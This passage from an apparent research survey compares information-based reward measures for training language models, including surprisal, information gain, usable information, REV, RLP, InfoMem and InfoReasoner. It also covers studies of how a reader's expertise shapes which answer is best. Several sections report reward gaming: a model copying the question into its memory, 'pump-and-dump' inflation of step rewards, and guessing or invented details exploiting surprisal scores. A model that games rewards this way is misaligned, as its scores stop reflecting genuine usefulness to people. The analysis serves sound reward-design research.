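Jiang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They suggest multiplying each weight by a relevance judgement, which a language model makes:

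weight = Rel(sentence the claim came from) × w(c)

Rel is 1 if the sentence is relevant and 0 if it isn't. This removes the reply about the unit number. But the formula as written applies Rel to a whole sentence. "Your train, unit 4271, leaves from platform 2" is clearly relevant, so both of its claims keep their full weight, and the unit number again counts for 13.3 bits. Judging each claim separately would fix this example. Even then, relevance would be all or nothing, and surprisal alone would rank the claims that pass. The results in the paper don't show how much the multiplier contributes.

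Surprisal also undervalues some claims that readers need. Someone reading a historical novel might ask whether a character was a real person. If she was, CORE would drop the one claim that answers the question, that she existed, because "exists" is on its list of bleached claims. The advice to see a doctor is probably among the most predictable parts of an answer about a baby's fever, and it may be the most important.

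A developer could write a separate list of bleached claims for each question, leaving out anything the asker wants to know. That would deal with the historical novel. But someone would have to consider what each question calls for, as the writer of a rubric does, and it wouldn't lower the surprisal of the unit number.

### Why false statements and noise look new

False statements often have high surprisal. At a station with four platforms, "Platform 7" has a higher surprisal than any true answer. A string of forty random digits also has a high surprisal, about 133 bits.

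To handle falsehood, CORE has its checker look for evidence for each claim it keeps. But if a developer adds up the surprisal of the supported claims, a model can still gain by guessing. Suppose a model is 50% sure which day of the year someone was born and 95% sure of the month. If all days are equally likely, the day has 8.5 bits of surprisal and the month has 3.6. Naming the day scores 4.3 bits on average and naming only the month scores 3.4, so the model does better by naming the day, even though it will be wrong half the time. A 4-bit penalty for wrong answers reverses this, reducing the averages to 2.3 for the day and 3.2 for the month.

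*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes the same trade-off in terms of possibilities. A more precise claim leaves fewer open, so it is easier to get wrong. The paper's method samples many answers from a model and writes a claim vague enough to cover a chosen share of them. If the model usually dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2019 or 2016, the method would first widen the claim to "2019 or 2020".

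Mistakes by the checker also matter more when claims have different weights. If the checker wrongly accepts 3% of invented details and rejected claims carry no penalty, an invented unit number earns 0.03 × 13.3 = 0.4 bits on average. Twenty of them earn 8 bits, four times as much as naming the correct platform.

In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, Shin and Kim (2026) faced a related problem when they tried to count new information. They studied a system that turns Korean conference talks on medicine and finance into question-answer pairs. They put each question to two leading language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without giving them any documents, and counted a pair as novel if a model's reply missed the core content of the answer. This is a yes-or-no version of surprisal, with the two models standing in for the reader.

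Shin and Kim point out that novelty alone would reward noise. If the speech recogniser garbles a sentence, no model will reproduce the result, so it will look new. They therefore called a pair "effectively novel" only if it was also factually correct and grounded, meaning it contained real subject matter and not a transcription error. In the basic version of the collection, 35.6% of pairs met all three conditions when novelty required both models to miss the content, and 55.6% did when one miss was enough.

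About 99.6% of pairs passed the noise check. A language model had written the pairs from the transcripts, and few recognition errors survived that step. The correctness check removed about 10% of all pairs. It was probably too strict, because two independent raters agreed with only 39 and 47 of the 60 rejections they reviewed.

In the same study, two optional clean-up stages together raised quality ratings on a five-point scale by 0.18 points among language models and 0.22 among human experts. The share of effectively novel pairs hardly changed, ranging from 35.6% to 36.9% under the stricter count. So a well-informed judge can prefer a version that contains no more new information.

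A question-answer pair can meet all three conditions without containing information anybody needs. For example, a question about a particular train's unit number, paired with the right answer, would be novel, grounded and correct even if nobody needed the number.

### Novelty and confirmation

Surprisal has no upper limit, so a reward based on it always favours the less expected of two true statements. In the early 1970s, the German scientists Ernst Ulrich and Christine von Weizsäcker developed an account of information in which novelty is useful only up to a point. A message that only confirms what the reader knows adds nothing, but the reader can't understand a wholly novel message because it has nothing in common with what they know.

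An announcement in a language the traveller doesn't speak is too novel to be informative. The traveller could hardly have predicted a word of it, yet learns nothing about the platform. "Platform 2" is useful partly because the traveller already knows what a platform is, that the platforms have numbers and where to find the signs. The right balance of novelty and familiarity differs between readers, since a sentence full of technical terms may be informative to an engineer and meaningless to a passenger.

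This account explains why more surprisal isn't always better, but it doesn't supply a replacement formula because it doesn't specify how much novelty is best. It also doesn't exclude answers like "Your train is unit 4271", which is easy to understand and combines a familiar kind of fact with a new one. That answer fails because the traveller didn't ask for the unit number and can't use it.

Confirmation can be useful, as van Rooy argued. A traveller who is 95% sure that their train leaves from platform 2 gets only 0.07 bits of surprisal from hearing it again, but may be glad of the confirmation before carrying a heavy suitcase over the footbridge.

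Surprisal is better for removing claims than for ranking them. With a suitable list of bleached claims (generic statements that are true of almost everyone) and a check for truth, a program can remove most trivial and repeated statements. Among the remaining claims, higher surprisal isn't evidence that a claim helps answer the question. The weights also depend on whose expectations the program uses, and CORE uses those of an imaginary reader who knows only the generic statements.

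## Information gain as a replacement measure

Information gain measures how much a message changes the reader's beliefs about the answer to a question. If a traveller wants to know the platform, "Your train is unit 4271" has high surprisal but zero information gain. News that the train is forty minutes late also scores zero, unless the developer adds a second question, such as when the train leaves.

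### Three versions that can disagree

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by the fall in uncertainty it would bring on average, over all its possible results. For a question whose possible answers are the messages m, this is:

expected fall = Σ p(m) · [H(before) − H(after m)]

A reward for a particular answer would use the fall in uncertainty for that message alone.

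A second version, Bayesian surprise, measures how far the reader's beliefs moved:

Bayesian surprise = Σ p(x | m) · log₂ [p(x | m) / p(x)]

The third, the gain on the truth, is the change in the log-probability of the true answer.

Suppose the train leaves from platform 2, and a commuter gives platform 2 a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The commuter trusts the station's messages, but not completely. After a message naming any platform, the commuter gives that platform a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each.

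| Message | Fall in uncertainty | Bayesian surprise | Gain on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Platform 2" (true) | 1.11 bits | 0.36 bits | +0.47 bits |
| "Platform 4" (false) | 1.11 bits | 3.05 bits | −6.13 bits |

The fall in uncertainty is the same for both messages because the commuter ends up equally confident either way. Bayesian surprise is more than eight times higher for the false message, because overturning a belief moves the probabilities further than confirming it does. Of the three measures, only the gain on the truth is higher for the true message.

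The commuter expects to hear "Platform 2" about 72% of the time and each of the other platforms about 9% of the time. If each platform and message comes up as often as the commuter expects, all three versions average 1.11 bits. They differ when a message misleads the reader, and a model in training may produce many misleading messages.

The choice of measure also affects whether a model gains by guessing. Suppose a model thinks platforms 2 and 4 are equally likely, and the same commuter asks it which one to use. Naming either platform reduces the commuter's uncertainty by 1.11 bits. If the model instead replies "It's platform 2 or 4" and the commuter believes it, the probabilities become 0.875 for platform 2 and 0.125 for platform 4, which reduces uncertainty by 0.81 bits. A reward based on uncertainty would favour the guess. A reward based on the change in the log probability the commuter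 gives the correct platform would favour the honest reply, which averages +0.32 bits compared with −1.43 for the guess.

A true message can also make the correct answer seem less likely, so that the gain on the truth is negative. Suppose another traveller gives the four platforms probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and must choose between the stairs to platforms 1 and 2 and the stairs to platforms 3 and 4. The train leaves from platform 2. After reading "It isn't platform 1", the traveller gives platforms 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67. The probability of the correct pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.17, a loss of 1.58 bits, and the traveller is now likely to take the wrong stairs.

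The other two versions give this message a score of 0.35 bits, since the traveller is now more certain about the pair. If the traveller had wanted the exact platform, the gain on the truth would also be positive, because the probability of platform 2 rose from 0.1 to 0.17. A developer who knows only that a statement is accurate can't tell whether it moved the reader toward the right answer to a given question.

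The loss may be temporary. If the answer continues "and it isn't platform 4", platforms 2 and 3 become equally likely and the correct pair returns to 0.5. The second statement regains the 1.58 bits that the first one lost. Gains on the truth from each statement always add up to the change over the whole answer, so a developer who scores complete answers can ignore the temporary loss, but one who rewards each sentence separately has to decide how to score it.

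### Information that a reader can extract

All three versions assume that the reader knows what a message implies, which isn't true of a traveller who hears an announcement in an unfamiliar language. Shannon's theory doesn't allow for this, because it measures what someone with unlimited ability could work out. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, even for someone who has no practical way to decode them.

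Xu and colleagues make the measure relative to an observer. They represent the observer by V, a set of predictors. Each predictor f takes a message x and gives a probability to every possible answer y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log f[x](y), over all f in V

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the observer gets no message. Usable information is the difference:

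I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose the four platforms are equally likely and an announcement names the right one in French. For a French speaker, V includes a predictor that matches each number word to its platform. The uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 0, so the announcement has 2 bits of usable information. For a traveller who can't tell the words apart, every predictor in V gives the same probabilities whatever the announcement, so the usable information is 0. A traveller who recognises only the word for "two" learns the platform a quarter of the time and otherwise rules out one, gaining 0.81 bits on average.

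If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's measure. Xu and colleagues also require that the observer can always ignore a message, so usable information is never negative. This holds for the average over many messages, but a particular message can still mislead.

Processing a message can increase its usable information, although in Shannon's theory it can never increase the information the message contains about something else. For the traveller who knows no French, translating the announcement raises the usable information from 0 to 2 bits without adding any facts. For the same reason, an answer that explains a technical term or works through a calculation can be more informative than one that makes the same claims in a form the reader can't follow, even though counting claims would give both the same score.

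Usable information is also easier to measure. Shannon's measure requires the true probabilities, which are hard to estimate for something as varied as text. To estimate usable information, a researcher trains one predictor with the messages and one without, then compares their errors on new examples. The result depends on which predictors the researcher chose, so it measures how much information a particular kind of reader can use.

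Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the measure to account for what an observer already has. If B is the existing information and R is the addition, then:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

This differs from comparing B and R as alternatives. The replies "It's platform 1 or 2" and "It's an even-numbered platform" each provide 1 bit, so subtracting one value from the other gives 0, but the conditional formula gives the 1 bit that the second reply adds to the first. The formula formalizes marginal information and takes the reader's abilities into account.

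Hewitt and colleagues developed the formula to study what the layers of a language model encode. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every word, and the researchers trained simple predictors to identify the word's part of speech from those numbers. Often the word alone is enough to identify it. For example, "platform" is nearly always a noun. By conditioning on the model's first layer, which encodes only the word itself, they could measure what later layers added from the surrounding sentence. In a model called ELMo, the third layer was 0.04 bits behind the second in an ordinary comparison, but only half that with the conditional measure. Part of the apparent decline came from the third layer losing information already available in the first.

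### Crediting an explanation for what it adds

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, applied the conditional measure to rationales, which are written reasons for the answer to a question. In one example, the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, and the answer is the refrigerator. A vacuous rationale would be "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", which combines the question and answer into a sentence without giving a reason.

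Earlier automatic measures checked whether a rationale helped a model predict the answer. A vacuous rationale does this very well because it contains the answer. REV therefore makes the vacuous rationale the baseline and scores only what the real one adds to it:

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

Here y is the answer, b is the vacuous rationale and r is the rationale under test. The predictor g′ takes only b as input, and g takes both b and r. If r only restates the answer, g and g′ predict y about equally well and the score is close to zero. If r supports a different answer, the score is negative.

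The predictors were two copies of the language model T5, trained on human-written rationales. In a test on common-sense questions, the two earlier measures gave vacuous rationales high scores, while REV gave them low ones. Crowdworkers also rated rationales from four sources for 230 questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the crowdworkers did, but both earlier measures reversed the bottom two. This agreement is about four averages, so it is weaker evidence than agreement about individual rationales.

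A second comparison used individual rationales that GPT-3 had written for the correct answers to 250 questions. REV agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time on whether a rationale supported the answer. The earlier measures gave most rationales a score of zero, because they count only whether a prediction changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

REV can't exceed −log g′[b](y), so a rationale can score above zero only if the first predictor gives the answer a probability below 1 even when its input states that answer. T5 evidently did, since the human rationales averaged 0.79 on one set of questions. A person who read the same input would know which answer it stated but might lack a reason to believe it. REV measures this only indirectly, through T5's confidence.

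The score also doesn't depend on whether the answer or the rationale is true. When GPT-3 and another model, LaMDA, wrote reasons before choosing their answers, GPT-3 chose correctly 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%. Yet LaMDA's average REV score was slightly higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.92 for GPT-3. A reward based on REV alone could therefore encourage persuasive arguments for wrong answers. The researchers recommend using REV alongside a measure of accuracy.

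### Rewards that use the known answer

Several training methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem by measuring the gain on an answer the developer knows is correct or on text the developer already has.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used the text. Their method, RLP, has a model write a thought partway through a document, before it predicts the next token. The reward for a thought c is:

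reward = log p(next token | earlier text, c) − log p̄(next token | earlier text)

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/4 without a thought and 1/2 with one, the thought's information gain is 1 bit. The baseline p̄ comes from a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions. According to the paper, a fixed baseline would fall too far behind the model as it improved, while a baseline with no lag would push the difference towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

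For the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, RLP raised the average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9%. After identical further training, the models scored 42.5% with RLP, 39.9% with the extra ordinary training and 39.3% with neither. In a separate comparison using equal computation, RLP reached 43.4%, while ordinary training reached 38.0% on 35 times as much text.

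Longer thoughts helped only up to a point. When the researchers capped thoughts at 64 tokens, the average score was 11.5%, far below the untrained model's. With a cap of 2,048 tokens it was 42.2%, and doubling the cap again made almost no difference. The reward doesn't penalize length, but extra text increases the reward only if it improves the prediction.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, applied the same idea to notes. Their model reads a long document in pieces while keeping a short memory, which it rewrites after each piece. At the end it answers a question from the memory alone. A reward for correct answers treats all successful runs alike, whether the memory holds the decisive evidence or the evidence buried in distracting material. InfoMem adds a term for how much the final memory M helps the model predict the correct answer y*:

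gain = [log P(y* | question, M) − log P(y* | question, no memory)] / length of y*

The researchers standardize the gains among successful runs on the same question, multiply them by 0.2, and add them to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. A correct run earns 1.2 if its gain is one standard deviation above the average and 0.8 if it is one standard deviation below, while a wrong run earns 0. When they also rewarded gains in unsuccessful runs, performance rose at first and then collapsed.

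They also tried rewarding memories that made the question more predictable, reasoning that a useful memory should relate to the question. The model quickly learned to copy the question into its memory, since it can see the question while it writes. The copy makes the question easy to predict but doesn't help answer it. The model can't see the answer during the run, so it has to find evidence for the answer in the document. Rewarding question predictability has the same weakness as counting claims, which can reward an answer for repeating facts the user supplied.

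| Reward | Questions about document collections | Memory of long dialogues | Finding repeated items | Questions with distracting documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.6% | 5.6% | 0.26% | 13.3% |
| Correct answers only | 16.4% | 10.0% | 0.06% | 34.7% |
| Predictability of the question | 18.2% | 8.0% | 0.12% | 26.2% |
| Predictability of the answer (InfoMem) | 19.5% | 12.8% | 0.28% | 36.8% |

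InfoMem scored highest on all four tests, although every model did very badly on the third. The experiments used one small model with 1.5 billion parameters and 512 training examples, so the advantage may not hold for larger models.

In a separate check, Han and colleagues compared the answer-based gain with three measures of similarity in meaning. For each question, they mixed the passage that contained the answer with two copies in which a language model had changed the crucial facts. Ranking the three passages by gain nearly always put the original first, with an average score of 0.977 out of 1. The similarity measures scored between 0.71 and 0.73, little better than the 0.61 that a random order would average. The altered passages covered the same subject in much the same words, so similarity couldn't separate them from the original.

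### Penalties for misleading documents

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used information gain to train models that search for documents before answering. In its method, InfoReasoner, the model answers the question 12 times with a retrieved document and 12 times without it. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein", and the program estimates the probability of each group.

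The researchers first define information gain as the fall in uncertainty across these groups. They then point out that this could reward a document for making the model "confidently wrong", as the false "Platform 4" does to the commuter. For training, they use the gain on the truth:

reward = log p(correct group | question and document) − log p(correct group | question)

A document that raises the correct group's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 has a gain of 2 bits, and one that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 has a gain of −2 bits. Hu and colleagues consider negative gains useful because these penalties discourage searches that return confusing or misleading material. They say negative gains occur because language models don't update their beliefs perfectly.

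But an ideal reader can have a negative gain too, as the traveller did after reading "It isn't platform 1". So the penalty can fall on an accurate document that was needed to reach the answer. The full reward averages the gains from all the searches in a run and adds a point for a correct final answer, so a later search can make up the loss.

For a model with 3 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose from 29.9% without the information term to 34.6% with it weighted at 0.6. The other four weights tested gave between 30.4% and 32.7%, with no clear trend, so some of the improvement at 0.6 may be chance. The trained model's responses were about 30% shorter than those of a model trained only on correct answers. The reward doesn't include length, so the researchers attribute the shorter responses to the model learning to pick out the key information.

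Hu and colleagues also tested combinations of documents. One question asked where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed. The first document identified the band as Buzzcocks, and the second gave Bolton as the place where Buzzcocks formed. Reading both gave a larger gain than the sum of the separate gains, another example of the non-additivity of claims. A reward that measures the change in the reader's beliefs accounts for this without valuing each claim separately.

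### Paying for progress only once

When a program scores every step of an answer, a model could raise its score by lowering the reader's confidence and then restoring it. Suppose the probability of the correct answer starts at 1/4, then goes to 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1 over four steps. If the program rewards every rise and ignores the fall, the steps earn 1, 0, 2 and 1 bits. The total is 4 bits, although the whole answer gained only 2.

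Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a separate team from the ones that trained models on rubrics, call this pattern "pump-and-dump". They prevent it by rewarding only new records. If ℓₖ is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after step k, and hₖ₋₁ is the highest value reached before that step, the reward is:

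gₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − hₖ₋₁)

In the example, the steps now earn 1, 0, 0 and 1 bits. The total always equals the highest value reached minus the starting value. The rule also doesn't penalize a dip on the way to the answer, such as the one that "It isn't platform 1" causes.

However, the rule doesn't penalize a final drop in the correct answer's probability. If the example stopped after the second step, the reasoning would earn 1 bit even though the correct answer had become less probable than at the start. An invalid step can also earn credit if it happens to make the correct answer more predictable. A longer chain of reasoning has more chances to raise that probability to a new high by accident, which gives the model some incentive to add steps.

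The researchers therefore combine this record-based reward with one for a correct final answer, and train the model to imitate its own correct solutions. On four text benchmarks, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 63.0% with the record-based reward and no reward for correctness, 63.9% with the reward for correctness, and 65.1% with the full method. Scoring the probability of the correct answer once, after all the reasoning, gave 60.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

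For questions about images, the full method also reduces the reward when the answer would be almost as predictable with a blank picture, which serves as another baseline. This lowers the reward for answers that could be guessed from the question's wording, and it raised average accuracy from 56.1% to 59.0%.

### Who the reader is in these experiments

In all four methods, the "reader" is a language model, and the developer knows the correct answer or the next piece of text in advance.

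| Method | What earns the reward | Baseline | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLP | A thought | The same text without a thought | The next token |
| InfoMem | The final memory | The question without a memory | The correct answer |
| InfoReasoner | A retrieved document | The question without the document | Any answer that means the same as the correct one |
| Record-based reward | A step of reasoning | The best prediction after any earlier step | The correct answer |

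Each method trains a model to produce or find text that helps the same model, and none measures whether the text would help a person. The baseline represents what the model already knows, which may be very different from what a particular person knows. If a model is already certain of a basic fact, a sentence stating that fact gets no reward, even though a beginner might need it. Using these rewards for answers to people would require a reader model that stands in for a person.

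Requiring a known answer is also restrictive. A question like "Which platform?" has one short correct answer whose probability is easy to compute, but a request for an explanation has many good answers. A program could measure how well a message helps a model predict one reference explanation, but the result would depend partly on the explanation's wording. InfoReasoner's groups solve this problem for short answers.

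The methods also don't show that padding disappears. A model can often skip irrelevant text without losing confidence in the right answer, but a person has to spend time reading it. Information gain removes the reward for padding, but a developer who wants to discourage it would still need to add a penalty for length.

### Message length and the receiver's gain

Spangher, Ho and colleagues provide some evidence in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (October 2026) that longer messages don't reliably produce larger gains, which would make length an inadequate substitute for all this computation. They split instructions that people give to language models into short fragments, such as "no filler words", and measured how much adding each fragment to various instructions improved a model's performance on a task. Across 360 fragments, they found no correlation between a fragment's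 length and its marginal gain.

This test is narrow because the fragments were parts of instructions and the gain was measured by a model's score on a task, which may differ from what a reader learns from an answer. The researchers had also discarded fragments that didn't help and cut the rest to the shortest version that still worked. This removed most of the padding, and therefore some of the variation in length that a developer would see in ordinary answers.

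A second experiment tested whether one model could pass a concept to another. The first model received a description of a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and used it to label some texts. The second model saw the labelled texts and wrote its own description of the rule. Spangher and colleagues then used both descriptions to label new texts, and measured the average fall in uncertainty, in bits, about one set of labels given the other. This measure shows whether the models share a rule, but not whether the rule is right. It did tend to be higher when agreement with human labels was higher, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.68.

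The most effective kind of message depended on the model using it. For models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, no form of description worked well. At 7 billion, an explanation of how the concept works was best for 47% of concepts. At 70 billion, the longest form, which combined a name, a definition, an explanation and examples, was best for 66%. So the larger models could use material that didn't help the smaller ones.

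However, extra material often added nothing. When the researchers added four labelled examples to each of 449 concept definitions, the two larger models gained an average of only 0.006 bits, and three smaller ones did slightly worse. The gain was clearly above the noise for 42 concepts with one of the larger models and 43 with the other. Only four of these concepts were the same for both models, about as many as chance would produce.

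## Whether the reader's knowledge changes which answer is best

A rubric gives an answer the same score for every reader, which is a problem only if different readers need different answers. Readers can learn different amounts from an answer and still have the same best answer. Suppose a full answer teaches a beginner eight things and an expert two, while a short answer teaches the beginner five and the expert one. The full answer is better for both, so a developer could reward it without knowing who is asking. The reader's knowledge matters to the choice only if it changes which answer teaches more, for example if the expert learns more from the short answer.

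### Experiments with fuller and sparser texts

In 1996, Danielle McNamara and colleagues reported two experiments on whether the best version of a text depends on what the reader already knows. Junior high school students read different versions of a science text. Some versions connected sentences more clearly, for example by replacing an unclear pronoun with a noun or defining an unfamiliar word. Some also stated the overall theme and filled in background that the writer had taken for granted.

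In the first experiment, students understood a biology text better when it was well organised and explained more. In the second, the researchers also took account of what each student already knew. Students who knew little about the subject did best with the fuller text, while those who knew more did better with the sparse one. The sparse text's advantage was mainly on tasks that tested understanding, such as drawing inferences and sorting key words into groups, and didn't extend to remembering what the text said.

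The researchers' explanation was that the gaps made knowledgeable students work out the connections for themselves. This is awkward for the marginal view, which holds that a statement's value is what it adds for a given reader and question. On that view, removing sentences that tell students what they could already work out should save them time, but it wouldn't obviously improve their understanding. The benefit also depends on wanting to understand the subject, so a traveller with three minutes to catch a train gains nothing from having to work out the platform.

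Connecting words may not be enough for readers who know little. A later study of fourth-grade children by McNamara and others suggests that adding these words without explanation is unlikely to make difficult texts much easier for them.

From the mid-1990s onwards, educational psychologists found a similar pattern in other teaching materials. A 2003 review by Slava Kalyuga and colleagues called this the "expertise reversal effect". Help that improves a novice's learning becomes less useful, and sometimes harmful, as the learner gains knowledge. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a 2010 experiment by Oksa and colleagues, in which novices learned more from extracts of a Shakespeare play when each line came with a modern translation and explanatory notes, while Shakespeare experts did better with the original text alone.

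According to a summary of Kalyuga's *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003), the harm occurs because an expert still has to pay attention to a note that contains nothing new. Processing the note takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once.

Many studies have replicated the effect, but more often as a partial reversal than a full one. In a full reversal, novices do significantly better with the help and experts do significantly better without it. In a partial reversal, only one of those differences is statistically significant. If novices clearly benefit from notes and experts aren't clearly worse off, a developer could reasonably give everyone the notes, and a rubric that requires them would be good enough. Only a full reversal shows that no single text is best for both groups, although a small study can easily miss a real difference.

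*Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) combined 8,776 results on how prior knowledge relates to learning. On average, the relationship between prior knowledge and knowledge gains was close to zero, but the results varied widely. A likely reason is that knowledge leaves people with less to learn but also makes new material easier to follow. The analysis didn't test expertise reversal, but it suggests that a developer can't predict how much readers will gain just from how much they already know.

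### A simulated reader who learns

In *KNOWSIM*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the question with chatbots. They built a simulated reader whose knowledge changes during a conversation, then compared its results with those of real people.

For each question, a language model turns a reference answer into a graph of about 10 to 30 concepts. Arrows run from each concept to the concepts that depend on it. One example, a probability problem about arranging lamps, has 14 concepts. To understand the total number of outcomes, a reader first needs the multiplication principle, the number of colour arrangements and the number of ways to choose which lamps are on. The graph resembles a rubric with the prerequisites added, and it is the same for every reader. What varies is how well the reader knows each concept at the start:

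| Level | Knows well | Partly understands | Struggling | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Intermediate | 55% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Advanced | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Lee and colleagues consider a reply well calibrated if its content is new to the reader, understandable given what they already know, and no more than they can take in at once. After each reply, a language model labels every concept as well explained, mentioned only briefly or absent. A good explanation moves the reader up one level on a concept, while a brief mention only moves a reader who was unaware of it to struggling. Readers can't get past struggling with a concept until they at least partly understand all its prerequisites.

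The simulator also limits how much a reader can absorb. Each concept in a reply adds 1.75 to the reader's load if they were unaware of it, 1 if they were struggling with it, 0.7 if they partly understood it and 0.35 if they knew it well. The reader's capacity τ is about 0.55 times the number of concepts in the graph. If the load L exceeds it, the simulator multiplies the reader's progress by:

1 / (1 + ((L − τ)/τ)²)

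For the lamp problem, the capacity is 8. A reply that mentions eight unfamiliar concepts has a load of 14, so each good explanation produces only 0.64 of a step. Partial steps carry over to later replies. For a reader who knows the same eight concepts well, the load is only 2.8. (The reader's own attempts at reasoning add to the load too.)

The simulator then computes three scores:

- Knowledge gain is the total number of steps the reader moves up, added over all the concepts.
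- Delivery calibration combines the share of explained concepts that the reader absorbed with the share of concepts they were ready to learn that they absorbed.
- Cognitive overload is the average load as a fraction of capacity, with a maximum of 1 for any reply.

Delivery calibration uses the same formula as F1@K, the score that combines precision with a count of supported claims. Suppose a chatbot explains ten concepts to a reader who was ready for eight and absorbs four. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5, and the score is 0.44. Unlike F1@K, delivery calibration gives a lower score when the chatbot explains something the reader already knows.

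### How closely the simulation matched people

Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations with chatbots. A ten-question test sorted participants into novice, intermediate and advanced groups. Each participant then had three conversations. In 372 of the conversations, participants worked on competition mathematics problems and took tests before and after. In the other 333, they discussed questions from professional fields such as psychology and education and took no before-and-after tests. After every conversation, they rated how well the explanations fitted their level, whether there was too much information at once, and the overall quality.

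Some participants talked to three different models, while others talked to one model that followed three strategies. The comprehensive strategy gave thorough explanations of up to ten sentences, whatever the user's level. The Socratic strategy mostly asked questions. The adaptive strategy gave novices one concept in three or four sentences and advanced users up to two concepts in four or five sentences, so matching an answer to the reader need not mean giving advanced users less.

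The researchers compared each pair of models or strategies at each knowledge level and checked whether the same one did better in the simulation and with people. They excluded pairs on which people's scores barely differed, which left 72 comparisons, a little over half the total. The simulation matched people on 27 of 37 comparisons for mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 for the professional questions (74%), compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

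The agreement was much closer for novices, at 23 of 25 comparisons (92%), than for the intermediate and advanced groups together, at 30 of 47 (64%). Lee and colleagues suggest that people who know more judge a conversation partly on things other than how much they learn. The simulator is therefore less reliable for intermediate and advanced readers, who are the most likely to find an answer redundant.

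It is also unclear how much updating the reader's knowledge contributed. Lee and colleagues compared KnowSim with simpler simulators on overall quality, the only score that all of them could produce. Across 22 comparisons, KnowSim agreed with people 77% of the time. A simulator that received a profile and the reader's initial knowledge, but didn't update that knowledge, agreed 73% of the time, or in one comparison fewer.

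### Which models suited which simulated readers

The researchers then used the simulator to test nine language models on 60 questions. The table shows three of them. Each model's rank is averaged across the three scores above and a judging model's rating of overall quality, and lower is better.

| Model | Novice: gain | Novice: overload | Advanced: gain | Advanced: overload | Average rank: novice | Average rank: intermediate | Average rank: advanced |
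|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 15.5 | 0.945 | 0.5 | 0.890 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 0.875 | 0.7 | 0.873 | 3.25 | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 0.882 | 0.6 | 0.879 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 3.00 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that no single model serves all users equally well. Of the nine models they compared, DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most but overloaded them more than any model except GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked sixth for knowledge gain among novices and first among advanced readers.

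The average ranks show a smaller change. Gemini 3.1 Pro was joint first for novices and first for advanced readers, and it lost the top rank only for intermediate readers. The gains for advanced readers are also tiny, at 0.3 to 0.7 of a step across the nine models. These readers had little room to improve, because the simulator ends a conversation when the reader knows 80% of the concepts well, which is roughly where advanced readers start.

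Lee and colleagues also classified what happened each time a model explained a concept. For novices, 37% of explanations failed because the reader lacked a prerequisite, 28% failed because the reader was overloaded, and only 11% helped the reader progress. For advanced readers, 89% of explanations were redundant and 3% helped the reader progress.

These figures partly follow from the simulation's design. A reader who knows 80% of the concepts well will already know about 80% of any concepts chosen at random. The simulation also defines an explanation as redundant, and as adding no value, whenever the reader already knows the concept well. The figures don't show that redundancy harmed anyone, either. If a reply to the lamp problem mentioned all 14 concepts to someone who knew them all, the load would be 4.9, well below the capacity of 8.

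Simulated readers also engaged with more of the concepts in the graph than people did (71–78% compared with 48–56% in a sample of the mathematics conversations). Lee and colleagues say that real users skip concepts they find irrelevant, even when they could understand them. A person may therefore want a narrower answer than the simulator would reward.

### What the people learned

For the mathematics conversations, the researchers measured each person's gain as a share of the improvement still possible:

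gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

| Level | Participants who compared strategies | Participants who compared models |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Intermediate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Advanced | 0.04 | −0.15 |

People learned little on average, and individual results varied far more than these averages did. The formula also gives a large negative gain for a small drop when someone starts with a high score. On a ten-point test, someone whose score fell from 9 to 8 would have a gain of −1.

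The most useful result would show whether the best strategy differed between novices and advanced participants. Lee and colleagues say the simulator captured such a difference. But they report the human scores only as averages for each level, not for each strategy within a level, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or whether it could be due to chance. They have released the conversations, so others can check.

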